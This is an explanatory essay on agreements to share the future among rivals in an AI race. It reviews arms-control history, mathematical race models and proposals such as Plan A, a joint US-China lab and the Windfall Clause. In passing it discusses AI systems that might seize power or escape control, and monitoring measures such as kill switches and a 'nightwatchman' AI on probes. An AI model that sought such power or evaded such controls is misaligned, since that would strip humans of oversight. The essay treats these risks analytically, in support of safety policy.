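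This would be very reassuring if the risk stayed fixed, but a country with a long lead could use some of it to work on safety. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that a cheating country that was certain to win could give up part of its dominance to lower the risk until cheating became attractive again. The risk also would not restrain a winner that already has safe superintelligence and only has to decide whether to pay. Aarne and Petrie add that treating defeat as no better than extinction makes agreements look more stable than they are, since most countries would rather lose to other humans than to AI.

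Catching a small violation might start a faster and more dangerous race than the one the agreement prevented, because under an agreement that relies only on verification, both countries keep large stocks of computing power that they could turn to forbidden uses overnight. Trust would also be hard to rebuild, since a country that discovers one secret data centre may suspect that there are others. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the cheating country could regain some trust by temporarily accepting more intrusive inspections.

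### What arms control has achieved

The Cold War showed that enemies can check each other's promises. The first limits on long-range missiles, in 1972, relied on satellites to count launch sites. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed almost 2,700 missiles, and each sent inspectors to the other's bases to make sure. Later treaties on long-range weapons continued the inspections, and American and Russian teams carried out more than 300 under the most recent one, New START.

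Inspections worked best for things that were large and easy to count. The 1972 ban on biological weapons had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly built an enormous programme while belonging to it. Data centres full of chips are large and easy to count, like missile silos, but new algorithms are harder to inspect because, as with biological weapons, a small group could develop them in an ordinary building. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict some AI research and rely on interviews and whistleblowers to detect violations. They also warn that advances in AI could weaken their whole scheme.

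None of these treaties had to restrain a country that could safely ignore its rival, since each superpower could still have destroyed the other. The agreements weakened when the balance of power shifted. The United States left the missile defence treaty in 2002, when Russia was far weaker than the Soviet Union had been, and broke no rule because it gave the required notice. Russia suspended New START in 2023, during its war in Ukraine, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Arms control is good evidence that rivals can monitor each other, but only weak evidence that the winner of an AI race would keep a promise to share.

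### Honour, law and reputation

A reader of Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* objected that powerful parties have often broken their promises to weaker ones. In the 1990s, Ukraine gave up the nuclear weapons on its territory in return for promises from Russia, the United States and Britain to respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022. Sanctions and a damaged reputation did not deter Russia, even though it was nowhere near having a decisive strategic advantage.

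A winner's own courts might hold it to its word. In 1868 the United States promised the Black Hills to the Sioux, and in 1877, after gold had been found there, Congress took them. The Supreme Court ruled in 1980 that the Sioux were entitled to compensation, which with interest came to more than $100 million. They refused the money because they wanted the land. An American court recognised the broken promise even though the Sioux had no power to force it to, but this took a century and didn't return the land. A Chinese court would be even less likely to hold the Communist Party to an agreement to share the future.

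Law should work better between companies, because a government can enforce their contracts, but Forethought sees gaps. An escrow account, which holds money until the parties meet their conditions, can't hold wealth that nobody has yet. In most common-law countries, people generally can't sign away income from a contract that doesn't exist yet, so a court might not enforce a promise to share a possible future windfall. And if a company's AI made it more powerful than its government, the courts couldn't enforce the agreement at all.

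The remaining safeguard is honour, which could work if the winner loses little by keeping its promise. On the logarithmic curve, a winner that keeps a promise to give away a tenth of the future loses about 1% of the value of total victory. Even a weak dislike of lying might outweigh that. A winner that promised half loses 7.5%, or the full 50% if its value is linear in its share of the future. Honour is therefore most useful in the same cases as the other safeguards, where the winner already has nearly everything it wants.

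The agreement also has to last. If there were a 1% chance each year that a dishonest government came to power and took back the loser's share, the agreement would have only a 37% chance of surviving a century. An honourable winner could reduce this risk by handing over the resources at once, along with the means to defend them, so that its successors couldn't easily take them back. Many winners would hesitate, because weapons that let the loser defend a tenth of the future might also help it attack the rest.

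## What promised shares do to speed and safety in the race

A country that will get nothing if it loses the race has a strong reason to skip safety tests that slow it down. A sharing agreement could weaken that reason if both sides expect the winner to keep its promise, because a country that is sure of a share either way has less to gain by hurrying. Nobody has observed a race to superintelligence in which the losers were promised a share, so the evidence comes almost entirely from mathematical models. These show what follows from certain assumptions, and real governments and companies may behave differently.

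### Trading caution for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model that much later work starts from. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins, so a weaker team can beat a stronger one by being less careful. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

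A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its "enmity" towards the rival. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is ahead by 0.2, and enmity is 1, so losing is worth nothing to either team. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, the follower can win by choosing slightly less than 0.3. It does so, because that gives it almost a 30% chance of success. The leader can protect its position only by lowering its safety level to 0.2, because the follower would then have to drop all precautions to win. At that level, the chance of disaster is 80%.

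If enmity is 0.5, the leader can choose a safety level as high as 0.4. The follower could still win by choosing slightly less than 0.2, but it would do just as well by losing, because a 40% chance of a success it values at 0.5 is also worth 0.2. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

The table shows the average chance of disaster when µ is 1. At that value, a team with the greatest possible capability that takes every precaution only ties with a team that has no capability and takes no precautions.

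| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0% | 47% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.25 | 20% | 58% | 45% |

Less enmity makes the race safer in every column. Five teams are more dangerous than two, except when capability matters much more than corner-cutting and each team knows only its own strength. In that case, extra teams make the race safer because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that took risks.

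Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries, merging projects or agreeing on common aims. They don't discuss promised shares, but these should also reduce enmity, because enmity in the model is the gap between winning and losing.

### How much a promise might help

Their formulas can be applied to Forethought's 10,000-unit race, in which the loser keeps 1 unit if there is no deal. Suppose a disaster is as bad as being left with 1 unit, so enmity starts at 1. If the winner promises the loser a tenth, winning is worth 3.95 points on the logarithmic curve and losing is worth 3, so enmity falls to 0.24. The next table gives the chance of disaster for two teams that know each other's capabilities, again with µ at 1.

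| Share promised to the loser | Logarithm | Square root | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| 1% | 42% | 63% | 66% |
| 10% | 22% | 52% | 63% |
| 25% | 12% | 37% | 52% |
| 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A promised share of 1% removes over a third of the danger if rivals value shares logarithmically, but even a 25% share leaves most of it if they value shares linearly. So the rivals who would find it easiest to sign an agreement are also the ones a small share would make much more careful.

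The promise has to be believable. If each team thought there was only an even chance that the winner would hand over the promised tenth, the danger on the logarithmic curve would fall to 49% instead of 22%. The promise also matters less if a disaster is much worse than losing, because the teams would then be more careful even without it.

### What rivals know about each other

In the first table, the race is safest when no team knows even its own capability, a result that surprised Armstrong and colleagues. Teams that learn they are close in capability have the most reason to cut corners on safety. This is a problem for a sharing agreement, because the inspections needed to check for cheating could also show teams how close they are.

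But the table also shows that inspections are less of a problem when enmity is low. If two bitter enemies each know only their own strength, learning the other's does not change the danger. At an enmity of 0.5, the same knowledge reduces the danger from 56% to 42%. A promised share could therefore make inspections safer as well as more acceptable.

In this model, the team with the higher score always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck affect who wins. They find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely. Revealing capabilities can raise or lower the danger, because rivals may learn that they are close and cut corners on safety, or learn that they are far apart and feel less pressure to do so. According to an earlier draft, *Information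 Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only if small leads are very decisive. Nobody knows how decisive a small lead in AI would be, so we can't use these models to determine whether inspections would make a race safer.

### Giving the winnings to charity

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, add a profit-sharing pledge to the model. Companies promise that the winner will give a fraction τ of its prize to good causes. "Donation enmity", written here as d, measures how much they dislike this. It is 0 if a company values the donations as highly as keeping the money, and 1 if it finds them as bad as a disaster. The pledge multiplies the enmity between companies by

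(1 − τ) / (1 − τd).

For example, if enmity is 0.5 and d is 0.4, a pledge of half the prize reduces enmity to about 0.31, because winners and losers benefit equally from the donated part and it matters less who wins. The pledge also makes success worth 20% less to the winner.

Whether companies should sign depends on how dangerous the race is. Suppose two companies are racing, enmity is 0.5, µ is 2, and they will know each other's capabilities once the race begins. Without a pledge, the chance of disaster is 23%. If they pledge the entire prize, neither has any reason to cut corners, and the chance falls to zero. Both gain from the pledge if d is below about 0.42. With five companies, the chance of disaster without a pledge is 45%, and all five gain from the pledge if d is below about 0.67. They would then sign even if they would rather let a rival keep the money than see it donated.

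Companies that sign before they know their positions must pledge everything to guarantee complete safety, because they may turn out to be almost equal. If they sign after learning their positions, they can pledge less. For example, if the leader would otherwise choose a safety level of 0.5 and d is 0.4, a pledge of 62.5% is enough for complete safety, and the leader's expected payoff rises from 0.5 to 0.75. But a leader already far enough ahead to be completely safe has no reason to sign at that point.

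Bova and colleagues assume the pledge takes effect only if every competitor signs, so nobody can benefit from the others' promises while refusing to make one. They conclude that an early pledge is credible because companies would rarely want to cancel it once they learned their positions. This is true during the race, when cancelling would bring back the danger, but afterwards a winner with safe AI could cancel the pledge, keep the money and lose nothing in the model.

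The companies' pledge sends the money to good causes, whereas a sharing agreement would pay the loser. On the same assumptions, giving part of the prize to the loser narrows the gap between winning and losing twice as much as donating the same amount. Giving the loser half of the prize closes the gap completely, while the companies would have to donate the whole prize to get the same result.

### Why danger alone may not slow a race

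Tan (2025) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that danger alone would not make rivals slow down. In the paper's model, two risk-neutral rivals each decide when to deploy AI. A catastrophe would hurt both equally, whoever caused it, so the risk of one doesn't affect their choice between leading and following.

Suppose that deploying the AI costs 1, the AI has an 80% chance of being safe, and a catastrophe would cost each rival 10. Without sharing, a rival deploys as soon as safe AI is worth 1.25, although it would not break even on average until safe AI was worth 3.75. The two rivals together would not break even until it was worth 6.25. A worse catastrophe would raise both break-even values but would not change the value at which a rival deploys.

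A share for the loser makes following more attractive. If π is the chance that the AI is safe, D is the cost of a catastrophe to each rival and I is the cost of deploying, the share that makes them wait long enough is

(1 − π)D / (I + 2(1 − π)D).

In the example, this is 40%, but it would be 49% if a catastrophe caused a loss of 100 instead of 10. So risk-neutral rivals need to share almost equally when the potential loss is large. Tan also recommends combining sharing with inspections. Inspections can reassure a leader early on that its rival is far behind, but near the end they may show a trailing rival that it is about to lose, and it may then rush out an unsafe system.

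In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find something similar for companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. As the number of companies grows, each puts more into speed. Above a certain number, they race even though they expect AGI to do more harm than good. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would affect a company whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well try to win.

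They also find that if one company convincingly commits to going slower, its rivals should slow down too. Their remedies include mergers and limits on resources. A sharing agreement makes coming first less valuable, so it might have some of the same effect without reducing the number of companies, but they don't test this.

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful that fear can stop a race. In their model, a country can pause to make its AI completely safe, or race and accept a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins. Pausing can therefore prevent a catastrophe, whereas in Tan's model a country that holds back faces the same risk from its rival.

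Their formulas imply that if two countries are evenly matched and there is little uncertainty about the technology, each would pause if its rival did, as long as a catastrophe was at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory was good. For a country to pause while its rival raced, a catastrophe would have to be at least 8.9 times as bad. If a sharing agreement halved the advantage of winning, these thresholds would fall to 0.3 and 3.9. So if both countries thought a catastrophe was five times as bad, each would pause under the agreement whatever its rival did, whereas without it each would pause only if it trusted its rival to do the same.

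A promised share could also persuade a laggard to pause. Suppose the leader has a 90% chance of winning if both countries pause. If a catastrophe is between about 1 and 3.7 times as bad as a safe victory is good, the leader pauses and the laggard races, hoping to overtake it. If sharing halved the advantage of winning, the laggard would pause too when that ratio was above 1.3.

### How much of the hurry comes from the prize

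In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to separate two reasons why AI companies go too fast: they want the prize for leading the market, and each counts only its own share of the danger it creates. In the main scenario, three companies race from AI that can automate programming to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The race takes 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. A common speed limit chosen to suit all three would lengthen it to 69 months and cut the risk to 6%.

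The prize starts as half of the industry's eventual value, and the companies share the rest equally. If they agreed to share half of the prize too, the part that depended on winning would fall to a quarter of the industry's value. Gan calculates that a reduction of this size would lower the risk from 75% to about 49%. With no reward for arriving first, the risk would be 12%, still twice as high as under the common limit, because each company would continue to ignore most of the danger to the others.

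These figures are illustrative because the 75% is an assumption and Gan sets the strength of competition to make the companies race at a chosen speed. At an assumed risk of 25%, removing the reward for speed closes 69% of the gap between racing and the common limit, compared with 91% in the main scenario. In both cases the prize matters a lot, but sharing it doesn't replace safety rules.

Restraint by one company reduces the risk much less than a common rule does. If one of the three slowed to the common limit alone, the risk would fall only to 57%.

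### Sharing discoveries instead of money

The leader could also share technology during the race. In Stafford and Trager (2022), *The IAEA Solution*, a laggard agrees not to pursue the most dangerous kind of AI, and in return the leader shares some of its other discoveries. The laggard also avoids repeating the leader's mistakes.

Regular payments wouldn't work as well as sharing discoveries. Once the leader was far enough ahead, the laggard could no longer threaten to race, so the leader would stop paying. The laggard would expect this and refuse the deal. A single large payment has the opposite problem, because the laggard could take the money and keep racing. Shared discoveries keep the laggard close enough to start racing again, which gives the leader a reason to keep sharing.

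When the rewards for coming first are high, such deals are possible only if the gap between the rivals is neither too large nor too small. A laggard that is very close to the leader would rather try to win, and one that is very far behind can't make the leader offer anything.

Stafford and Trager compare this arrangement to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries that gave up nuclear weapons received help with civilian nuclear power. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have. The treaty is encouraging evidence, although American security guarantees also persuaded some countries not to build them. The bargain was also different, because countries with nuclear weapons were trying to stop others from getting them, not to settle which of them would dominate the world.

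A distant promise of a tenth of the future has the same weakness as regular payments. Sharing discoveries could support the promise by keeping the rivals close together in the race until they found a way to enforce it. Gan's model offers some support for sharing discoveries, because if every company published its findings immediately, none could get ahead and all would slow to the common limit. In practice, companies would publish late or keep some findings private, and foreign rivals would read what they published.

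### How promised shares could backfire

Insured people sometimes take less care because somebody else will bear part of the loss, which economists call moral hazard. A laggard with a guaranteed share might likewise spend less on safety research or on protecting its models from theft, and rely on the leader to prevent disasters. This would matter if the laggard's AI could also cause a disaster. In Emery and colleagues' draft, the race becomes more dangerous as safety depends more on the loser. This is partly because losers tend to be weaker teams that cut more corners, and partly because each side relies on the other's precautions.

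However, a share also gives the laggard something to lose. At an enmity of 1, a losing team gets nothing whether or not there is a disaster. If it has been promised a tenth and values its share logarithmically, a disaster would make it lose about three-quarters of what winning would be worth. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) likewise finds that when rivals are only moderately hostile, a laggard doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. An agreement could reduce the remaining moral hazard by cutting the share of any country that failed a safety inspection.

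Less effort by the laggard would slow the race, but it would also leave the laggard less able to punish a rival that cheats.

Promised shares might also attract new competitors. If every serious contender is guaranteed part of the future, more teams have a reason to become one. When everyone knows everyone's capabilities, two teams with an enmity of 1 and five teams with an enmity of 0.5 both face a 67% chance of disaster. So if a promise halved the enmity between the two teams but drew in three more, the risk would stay the same. Fixing the list of recipients early would avoid this, as would giving shares to countries that have never tried to compete.

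Shares that depend on power also give the parties a reason to speed up before signing. According to research that Emery and colleagues review, states that others think are weak tend to arm in secret to get better terms.

This sprint need not be as reckless as the race itself. Suppose a country can raise its chance of winning from 50% to 60% by taking risks, and that a disaster is as bad as losing. In a race for everything, it should accept up to a 17% risk of disaster for that gain. If an agreement under Nash's rule is coming, the same gain would raise its share from 50% to about 59%, and on the logarithmic curve it should accept no more than a 2% risk. If value is linear, it should still accept up to 17%. The danger would last longer if the negotiations had no deadline, since each country could keep trying to improve its position.

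People may not behave as any of these models assume. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) compares people with leading language models in a game about two companies racing to develop AI. Each round, a company moves forward one step if it plays safe and one and a half if it doesn't. The company that gets further wins a prize of 100, but may then lose everything because of its unsafe moves. The language models chose more extreme strategies than the people, who varied more. The game doesn't test a sharing agreement, because the loser gets none of the prize and isn't harmed by the winner's unsafe moves. Experimenters could change both rules to see whether a guaranteed share made the players more careful.

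## Proposals for states, companies and AI systems

Researchers have drafted sharing agreements for governments, for companies and for AI systems that might otherwise try to seize power. Most of these drafts cover things such as computing power, models or profits rather than the future itself, because those are easier to count and hand over.

### A treaty to divide the future

Forethought's proposal is the most direct. The United States and China would sign a treaty while each still thought it might win the AI race, fix their shares of future resources, and install automated systems to monitor each other. They would enforce the treaty through retaliation, jointly built AI and AI systems that bind their owners. Forethought considers deals between great powers the most promising early agreements but also the hardest to bring about. The paper's author is unsure whether anyone could enforce one,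 but is "more hopeful than not".

The immediate suggestions are modest. Diplomats could begin building frameworks for such treaties, and researchers could work out which mistakes should make a deal void. Forethought also gives people outside the two governments a reason to want a treaty: anyone unsure which values are right should prefer a future shared by groups with different values, who can trade with each other, to one shaped by a single set of values.

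The essay *On owning galaxies* scorns the idea that today's property claims will survive superintelligence. This objection is a bigger problem for people who expect to exchange their OpenAI shares for moons than for two governments that agree to share the future, because a government that can defend a galaxy doesn't need a court to recognise its title. But a government that lost the race and had only a signed treaty would be in the same position as the shareholders.

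### Slowing down first and dividing space later

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* (Daniel Kokotajlo and others, July 2026) is a detailed scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI down together. It is presented as a recommendation, not a prediction. The two countries take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, track down existing ones and move nearly all of them into data centres that both can inspect. They publish their AI research and keep to a shared limit on AI capabilities, which they raise together. In the mid-2030s they pause once AI is as good as the best human experts, and use that AI to work on safety. Superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

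In *Introducing Plan A*, the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, argues that China might accept because its leaders also fear losing control of AI and, since they are behind, an enforced tie would improve their position. Other countries would follow the same rules in return for data centres on their territory, access to the AI systems and a share of the wealth.

Under Plan A, the United States and China preserve the tie between them, which would take constant effort. If their economies started out equal and the American one grew by 150% a year while the Chinese one grew by 100%, the American economy would be nine times the size of China's after ten years. The countries therefore confine the fastest growth to monitored zones and limit it to one doubling a year. If the deal collapses, each destroys the computing power that the other has added since signing. According to *AI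 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, each country could hold kill switches for its rival's new data centres. Alternatively, the United States could build its new data centres in Mongolia and China could build its own in Canada, where destroying them would be less likely to start a world war.

The main text doesn't divide space. Alexander says the team moved the subject to an epilogue and a supplement because it worried that policymakers in Washington would find galaxy auctions too weird. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* describes the scheme, which gives a broad range of people claims on space that they can then sell. Options in the supplement include making owners wait before they sell and releasing the resources in stages, with 10% now, 10% in a century, 10% in a millennium and so on. The epilogue's plan also gives 10% of resources to people who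 behaved altruistically. Universal rules forbid slavery and torture.

This scheme divides space among people rather than governments. A commenter on *AI 2040 Plan A*, the team's post on the Alignment Forum, puts the average person's claim at about a ten-billionth of everything humanity can reach. MacAskill estimates that humanity can reach 20 billion galaxies, which would give each person two. If the American and Chinese governments instead took half each and divided it equally among their citizens, each American would get about 29 galaxies, each Chinese citizen seven, and everyone else none.

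If Plan A works, nobody wins the race, so the two countries could leave the division until 2040 and spend a decade learning what they were dividing. They would lose little of the surplus as long as their odds stayed close to even. But if the plan failed, they would be racing again with no agreed shares, and the chance to insure would disappear once people knew who would win. To limit that risk, they could sign a modest guarantee, such as a tenth for the loser, on the same day as the slowdown.

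Claims on distant galaxies would also be hard to protect, because if a colony seized a neighbouring galaxy, others might not find out for millions of years. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) develops a suggestion from the supplement that every probe carry a superintelligent AI to stop colonists from seizing what belongs to others. The AI would also stop them from creating astronomical suffering or endangering the rest of the universe. It would need a decisive strategic advantage in its own colony, so a bug shared by all the nightwatchmen could be a disaster everywhere. The paper leans against the proposal unless there are strong guarantees that the AI would enforce only those narrow rules.

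The supplement warns that people who expect bargaining power to determine their share of the future will spend the intelligence explosion trying to gain more of it. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue* argues that tradable claims would have the same effect, because whoever was richest when AGI arrived could buy the galaxies. It recommends banning sales or leaving most of space unassigned. Unequal ownership of galaxies could matter more than differences in luxury do today, since more energy would let a digital mind live longer. Someone with 1,000 galaxies might live 1,000 times as long as someone with one.

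The political objection is more urgent. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that Plan A attracts China with the concessions Washington is least likely to make: access to American algorithms and time to catch up. A deal that preserved the American lead would look to Beijing like containment. The side most likely to win usually prefers to wait rather than agree to share, and better inspections don't solve that problem.

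Plan A puts the chance of something like it happening at 5–20%. Even if it does, Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% risk of total catastrophe. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same.

### A convention at the start of the explosion

MacAskill (2026), in *Idea*, proposes that the United States pause frontier AI development for a month and host an "intelligence explosion convention" once a panel of experts confirms that AI has crossed an agreed technical threshold. Any country that could show it had also paused could send delegates. They would draft treaties on AI safety, on who owns newly accessible resources in space and on Earth, and on protecting democracy and people who lose their jobs.

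The timing is a compromise between agreeing early and agreeing late. Delegates would have better AI advice than they could get today, but ideally no country would yet have an irreversible lead. Countries would pause because they wanted a say in the treaties.

A month is very short, though. Governments took nine years to negotiate the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. Delegates would probably have to choose between texts drafted years before, so the convention would work best as a deadline for other proposals. If AI were speeding up progress tenfold, the leader would also give up ten months of ordinary progress by pausing for a month. A government that expected to win within weeks would have a strong reason to dispute the panel's finding. The United States does not appear to have made any such commitment.

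### A joint laboratory

Models are easier to share than most military technology, because a country can give away a copy and keep the original. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, point out that the trailing country could catch up instantly if the leader handed over its best model. But either country might keep a better model secret and share an inferior one.

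One proposal is to merge a leading laboratory from the United States and one from China, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, into a single laboratory called "OpenSeek". Both governments would put their AI investment into it, so that it had the best researchers and the largest supply of chips in the world. It would train one base model and adapt it into an American version and a Chinese version. The governments would also divide the computing power for running the models roughly equally, since a model would be little use to a country that could run only a ten-thousandth as many copies as its rival.

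Goldstein and Salib prefer this proposal to AI disarmament because a country that gave up advanced AI would lose the medicine and wealth it would bring, whereas giving up missiles frees money for things like hospitals. Their proposal doesn't require anyone to promise a share of the future, because neither country would ever be far enough ahead to take it all.

The scheme depends on the joint laboratory staying ahead of everyone else, including any secret project run by its own sponsors. Such a project could start with everything the laboratory knew. Equal computing power at the start wouldn't guarantee equal power later if one country were better at using AI to build factories and weapons. OpenSeek still does not exist, more than a year and a half after Goldstein and Salib published the idea.

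### One AI for everybody

Governments could also build a single superintelligence to serve values they had agreed on. They would share influence over its goals instead of territory or chips. The best-known version is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004. An AI following CEV would do what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer, as far as those wishes agreed.

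Some people prefer CEV to dividing space because they don't trust those who would own it. One participant in the discussion of *AI 2040 Plan A* isn't convinced that it is a good idea to give large parts of the universe to religious fundamentalists and other fanatics. Another replies that people used to fight wars over religion, and that agreeing to live and let live worked better than most alternatives.

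A common objection to CEV is that a person who had thought for 1,000 years might want things that seem alien to her present self. One commenter suggests that the AI should instead do what the wiser self would do to help her present self, and act only where many simulated versions of the wiser self agreed. The same commenter admits to having no short explanation of CEV that an ordinary clever reader would find fair.

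Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is at a serious disadvantage in a negotiation because a government would have to accept the result of a calculation that nobody has performed, whereas it would know what it was getting if it were offered half the galaxies. It would also have to trust the one AI completely, because no rival would be left to correct a mistake. The nations would still have to bargain over how much weight the AI gave each of them. CEV remains a philosophical idea, with no treaty text or tested method of building it.

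### Shares for countries that stay out of the race

Some proposals offer benefits to countries that agree not to compete. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), MacAskill imagines an organisation modelled on Intelsat, which Western countries founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. The United States and eight allies would found "Intelsat for AGI" and ban all frontier training outside it.

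The United States would have 52% of the equity and the other founders 15%. Countries and companies could buy another 23%. The last 10% would be divided among all countries in good standing, meaning those that had agreed to stop training frontier models. Half of this would be split equally and half according to population. These countries would also get cheap access to the AI, trade in AI products and a promise that nobody would use AI to violate their sovereignty. Any country that refused would lose all AI-related trade.

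The allies would need some protection from the United States. Half of the data centres would be outside America, and every founder would have access to kill switches. Each would also hold part of the encrypted model, which nobody could unlock without the consent of two-thirds of the founders. America could decide ordinary questions alone, but not what values to give the AI. *How to make the future better* similarly supports multilateral projects because even a democracy that dominated the world might turn autocratic once it no longer needed human workers or soldiers.

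China would get about 0.9% of the equity without buying any. The table below compares this share with those from other divisions, using Forethought's 10,000-unit race. It shows the highest chance of winning at which a country should still accept each share. For simplicity, it treats equity as a share of the future and counts only the claims of a country's own citizens.

| Division | Country | Share | Logarithm | Square root |
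|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split between the two | Either | 50% | 92% | 70% |
| Equal claims for every person on Earth | US | 4% | 65% | 19% |
| | China | 17% | 81% | 41% |
| Intelsat for AGI | US | 52% | 93% | 72% |
| | China | 0.9% | 49% | 9% |

On the logarithmic curve, both countries would accept equal claims for everyone if the American chance of winning were between 19% and 65%, and both would accept Intelsat for AGI if that chance were between 51% and 93%. On the square-root curve, neither arrangement would be acceptable to both countries at any odds. So only very cautious rivals would gain enough from sharing to be generous to the rest of the world or to the United States.

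A more basic weakness of the draft treaty is that it sets up only interim arrangements. The permanent ones could wait until five years after AGI arrives, or 2045 if that is sooner. By then everyone would know who was strongest, and a country that had stopped training its own models would have little left to bargain with. MacAskill describes the note as work in progress and doesn't currently plan to take it further.

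### Agreeing not to build superintelligence

If two governments can track nearly every chip, inspect each other's data centres and keep an agreement for a decade, they might do better to agree not to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues propose such an agreement, lasting until somebody knows how to build it safely, which could take decades. A halt would also guard against losing control of the AI, which an agreement to share the gains cannot do.

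A halt would leave useful technology undeveloped and require Washington to give up the American lead. Alexander also thinks it might not last. The nuclear deal with Iran survived barely two years, and the main treaties limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons have lapsed. The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors would miss about 1.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using them would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. But better chips and algorithms would gradually let smaller groups build dangerous AI. Alexander concludes that countries should use the time to build safe AI before the agreement fails.

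These reasons for ending a halt are also reasons to make it stricter. *AI 2040* also describes a "Plan S", which freezes AI capabilities but lets chip factories expand slowly. A commenter points out that this could make the eventual race much faster, and suggests reducing the number of chips and banning research into better ones.

Whichever side is right about speed, a halt that ends once superintelligence is safe only postpones the question of who gets what. The halt would be a good time to settle that question, because the odds of winning would still be uncertain and each country would have less reason to break the halt if it knew that losing a later race would not ruin it.

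### What governments have endorsed

No government appears to have endorsed an agreement to share the future with its rivals. In June, the historian Ferguson (2026) found "little sign" of even an AI arms control agreement between the United States and China. The closest they had come was a November 2024 statement in which Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

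Governments have endorsed sharing in much vaguer terms. In 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted two resolutions without a vote, one led by the United States and the other by China. Both called for helping poorer countries benefit from AI, but neither included a fixed share for anyone.

Existing space law would get in the way of a deal between the United States and China. Both belong to the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which says that exploration should benefit all countries and that no nation may claim territory in space. A treaty that gave each of them half of the galaxies would seem to break it, although a member can leave with a year's notice. A 1979 agreement went further and called the Moon's resources the common heritage of mankind, but fewer than 20 countries belong to it, and neither the United States nor China does. The Stimson Center's *Beyond the Space Race* quotes Scott Pace,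 who ran the US National Space Council under President Trump, as denying that space is a "global commons" or any kind of common heritage.

### The Windfall Clause

Companies could make promises without waiting for governments. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom proposed a common good principle, which holds that superintelligence should serve all of humanity and widely shared ethical ideals. He suggested that a company could commit itself to this principle by promising to distribute any annual profits above, say, a trillion dollars.

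In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues turned this suggestion into a detailed proposal called the Windfall Clause. A company that signs it must give away part of its profits if they exceed a set fraction of world output. A fraction works better than a fixed sum because inflation, or an economy transformed by AI, could make a trillion dollars unremarkable. In their illustration, the company gives away none of its profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% of those between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of those between 1% and 10%, and 50% of those above 10%. The table applies these brackets to a world output of $120 trillion, roughly today's level.

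| Annual profit | Company gives away | Part of its profit |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | Nothing | 0% |
| $1 trillion | $9 billion | 1% |
| $3 trillion | $371 billion | 12% |
| $20 trillion | $6.2 trillion | 31% |

The oil company Saudi Aramco has already earned enough to reach the lowest bracket. It made $161 billion after tax in 2022, when 0.1% of world output was about $101 billion, so it would have owed around $600 million.

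Signing early is cheap because the higher payments are so unlikely. A company with a one-in-1,000 chance of making $3 trillion in some future year gives up $371 million on average for that year, and may gain goodwill from employees and governments immediately. If the payment falls due, its shareholders will be rich enough to hardly miss the money. A sharing agreement is attractive for the same reasons, except that it benefits the companies that lost rather than humanity in general.

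In the model by Bova and colleagues, companies that sign before they know their positions must pledge the whole prize to remove every reason to cut corners. The clause's brackets never take more than half, so it would do less to calm a race.

Promising to share a windfall costs a company little at first, but keeping the promise could become very expensive. A company that owed $6.2 trillion a year could move its profits to a subsidiary that had never signed the pledge, or reinvest its earnings so that it reported hardly any profit. Investors might sue to stop the payments, and a company with superintelligence might ignore court rulings. A government could tax the windfall instead. The tax would bind companies that had refused to sign, but the money would go to one country's treasury and might never reach the rest of the world.

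### What AI companies have promised

No leading AI company appears to have signed the Windfall Clause. OpenAI has come closest. From 2019, it capped its investors' returns, at 100 times their money for the earliest ones, with anything above the cap going to the non-profit that controlled it. It dropped the caps when it reorganised in October 2025. The non-profit instead received about 26% of the company, with a right to more shares if their price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. It will therefore share any windfall with the other shareholders, whose returns are now unlimited.

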